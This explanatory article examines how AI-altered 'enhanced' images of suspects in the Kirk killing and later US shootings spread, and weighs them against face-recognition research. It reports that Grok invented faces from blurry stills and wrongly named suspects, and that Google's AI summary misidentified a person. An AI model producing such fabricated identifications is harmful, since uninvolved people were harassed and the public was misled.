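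Officials also disagreed about whether the family had recognised the suspect from photographs or from the video. Governor Cox said the father had recognised his son in photographs, according to ABC7 News' *Patel touts his record at hearing*, while FBI director Patel wrote in a post quoted by Audacy that it was the video. According to the charging document, the mother recognised him first, from a photo. The timing fits that account better, because the friend was already with the family when he called the sheriff at about 8 p.m., only minutes after officials had shown the video at their news conference.

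The charging document does not identify the photo, but it refers to a "surveillance image" in the news. The parents, who thought they knew the man in it, therefore very probably saw an official picture rather than one of Grok's, even though altered copies were widespread on X and Facebook. About ten hours passed between the FBI's first release and the friend's call, so the altered pictures cannot have delayed the surrender by more than that, if they delayed it at all.

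### Why relatives can recognise a blurry figure

In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed volunteers clips of ten lecturers walking into a psychology department in Glasgow, filmed by a cheap security camera at the entrance. The volunteers then looked at good photographs of 20 lecturers and rated how sure they were that each had appeared in the clips. Students whom the lecturers had taught did very well, but students from other departments and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service did very poorly.

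In a second experiment, 25 psychology students tried to name the people in three-second clips. They correctly identified 73% of the lecturers, even though the researchers had edited most of the clips to hide something. The students had been relying on the face despite the poor picture quality, so hiding the head made them extremely inaccurate when they saw a person for the first time. Hiding the body or disrupting the walk made little difference.

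This makes an invented face a serious problem for the people most likely to identify someone. If Grok keeps the cap and shirt but changes the face, it removes the information relatives use most. But none of these studies tested AI-altered pictures, so nobody knows how often the changes would stop a relative from recognizing the person.

The Glasgow students also had an advantage because they expected to see their lecturers in that building. Burton and colleagues did not know whether the students would have recognised the lecturers in a recording of a crime. Recognition can also be wrong even when the viewer is confident, and the students failed to reject 8% of the strangers in the clips. The parents' reaction helps explain how the search ended, but it does not prove who was on the staircase.

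The person of interest was also wearing sunglasses. In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of good-quality photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. When one face wore sunglasses, participants were right about 92% of the time with celebrities and 81% with strangers, compared with 50% for guessing. Relatives may do better still. In a 2026 study, *Visual exposure to masked faces benefits personally familiar but not famous face recognition*, participants recognised people they knew personally more accurately than famous people, and masks over the lower face reduced accuracy less for the people they knew.

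Strangers do much worse with poor video. In *Masked and elusive*, Sagana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 229 people compare degraded footage of staged crimes with a clear photograph of a suspect. They could pause and replay the footage freely. They were right 74% of the time when the culprit's face was visible and 59% when a hat and scarf hid everything but the eyes. Studying the same face for longer may not help much either. In *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (2001) found that brief familiarisation helped little unless it encouraged viewers to think about the face in a "deep" or "social" way.

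Sagana and colleagues cite earlier work in which strangers' accuracy was as low as 29% with security-camera images but 64% with better stills, so it is understandable that people on X wanted a sharper picture. However, the better stills contained more information about the real person. An AI-altered picture only looks better, so it can make a stranger more confident without making them more accurate.

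### Did the pictures cause false tips?

Patel told a Senate committee that the FBI received more than 11,000 tips in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Key takeaways from Patel's Senate hearing* (2025). Cox gave a figure of more than 7,000 over 30 hours after the shooting, so Patel was presumably counting from the release of the first pictures. Neither figure shows how many tips were wrong or what prompted them, so it is unclear how many, if any, came from altered pictures.

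The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry on the pictures is weak evidence that they caused harm. *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025) describes them as "complicating the investigation" but gives no example of a false tip or wasted time, and the summary is labelled as AI-written.

The AI-made video on X probably gave people the most direct way to send in a false tip. Lead Stories documented that the post included the FBI's real telephone number along with the invented face, so a viewer who thought they recognised the man could have called at once. No official or news outlet seems to have reported such a call, though the FBI may not have asked callers which picture they had seen. Bueermann's other concern, that people might decide not to call, is even harder to check because those decisions leave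 no record.

People could also make false matches without AI. A user on the message board 4chan put a photograph of an uninvolved man next to a security-camera picture and wrote "This is my guess", according to Lead Stories. Even a published list of every wrong name investigators received would not by itself show how many came from altered pictures.

### False names from other sources

Some false identifications had nothing to do with the pictures. On 10 September, the day before the FBI published any stills, an X post named an uninvolved man as the shooter and claimed that the authorities had confirmed it. Lead Stories found that they had not. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026), PolitiFact's review of misinformation about the killing, also blames live television commentary for false information in the first hours.

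Apart from its pictures, Grok named the wrong suspect in written answers. It later posted a correction, but by then the man's name and face were circulating on X, according to CBS News. On the evening of 11 September, the AI summary above Google's search results also wrongly identified the last person to question Kirk as the person of interest. The statement was gone by the next morning.

S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that AI chatbots choose likely words and do not check facts. He also said people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. That could make a false name from a chatbot more persuasive than the same name from an anonymous account.

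Brooksby said that people had harassed a retired deputy who has the same name as the accused's father, because of a rumour that the father was a deputy who had handcuffed his own son.

### The "wrong man" claim

The altered pictures had a more visible effect after the authorities released the accused's booking photo on 12 September. People put an AI-altered picture next to the booking photo and concluded from the differences that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. DW found users citing the ears, mouth and shape of the face.

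A TikTok account called Politic Nick posted one such comparison with the caption "FBI has the wrong assassin". "The mouth is different, the chin is different," the speaker said, then moved on to the shape of the face, the nose and the lips. The video had 1.4 million views when Gizmodo reported on it a few days later. On X, Jackson Hinkle and Anastasia Maria Loupis, who both have high-profile accounts, focused on the mouths. The view count doesn't measure how many people were convinced, since some will have watched out of curiosity or to mock the claim, but Gizmodo described the idea as very popular on several platforms.

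The argument works only if the altered picture shows the real face of the person on the staircase. Grok had invented much of that face, which would probably have differed from the booking photo whether or not the police had the right man, so the difference is not evidence for or against the accused. A close resemblance would not have been good evidence against him either, because the TikTok speaker's method would also have implicated Maduro, whom one of Grok's pictures resembled.

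People who don't know a face are also bad at matching two real pictures of it, such as the booking photo and the original FBI still. Noyes and colleagues note that people frequently mistake two photographs of the same unfamiliar person for photographs of two different people. Burton and colleagues describe tests in which the error rate was about 25% to 30%, even with high-quality video and photographs taken on the same day. Some people might well have decided that the FBI had the wrong man without seeing an altered picture, but the altered pictures gave them sharp, specific differences to point to, which a blurry still could not.

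The picture comparison does not seem to have lasted as a prominent theory. Putterman's review, published on 8 September 2026, does not list it, though it covers other uses of AI, including fake tribute songs and a hastily generated book about the killing. Such a review cannot include everything, so some people may still be sharing the comparison.

People still make the broader claim that the accused was not the shooter, but with a different argument. Court filings in March 2026 revealed that federal examiners could not conclusively match a bullet fragment to the rifle. People took this to mean that the bullet came from another gun. Experts told PolitiFact that an inconclusive result is not unusual and often means the fragment is too damaged or has too few marks to compare. The same examiners did match a spent cartridge case to the rifle.

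### Later shootings

People have since used AI in the same way after other shootings, with different results. In January 2026 a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Witnesses had filmed the agent wearing a mask, and users on X asked Grok to "unmask" him. Grok generated an image of a full face, and the image soon circulated with a name, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

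People targeted at least two uninvolved men with the same or nearly the same name. One, a gun shop owner in Missouri, woke up to find people attacking his Facebook page. He pointed out that he did not live in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it was monitoring a suspected "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

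Harm to identifiable people is much better documented in the Minnesota case than in the Kirk case, but it is uncertain whether the altered picture contributed to it. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) cites NPR as saying that the picture contributed to the false identification. NPR itself reported only that the picture and the name circulated together, and that it was unclear where the name came from. Someone may have matched the invented face to a real man, or attached a name that was already circulating.

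Later that month, immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in the same city. An X user posted a sharp AI-altered picture made from a very blurry video frame of the struggle before the shooting. Lead Stories compared the picture with the footage and found that it gave one agent no head and another a clearly visible wedding ring. Some viewers thought it showed a gun in Pretti's hand, but other videos showed that an agent had already disarmed him by that moment.

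This mistake was about what Pretti was doing, which matters a great deal in judging whether the officers had reason to shoot. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat told CP24 that after the government released a photo of the gun it had taken from Pretti, people used AI to look for it in the blurry footage, and the tools produced a detailed gun that did not match the real one.

In August 2026, after a shooting at an In-N-Out Burger restaurant in Idaho, the *New York Post* published an altered picture that supposedly showed the gunman with his weapon. It credited an X user who had described the picture as "enhanced" in a post with more than 1.4 million views. *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation* (Tuquero, 2026) traced the picture to what looked like a lower-resolution version on Facebook and Reddit. Unlike the FBI stills, that source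 picture had no confirmed origin, and a police spokesman could not immediately say whether the image was authentic.

The gunman was already dead, so the picture could not have hindered a search for him, and Tuquero does not report that anyone mistook another person for him. But readers of a large newspaper saw a face that was probably wrong. Researchers at Northwestern University pointed to a wavy wall and forearms that joined the weapon unnaturally. The face also did not match a college photograph that a law enforcement source had confirmed to ABC News. Tuquero doubted the altered picture because of this mismatch, while the TikTok speaker had used the same kind of mismatch to question the arrest.
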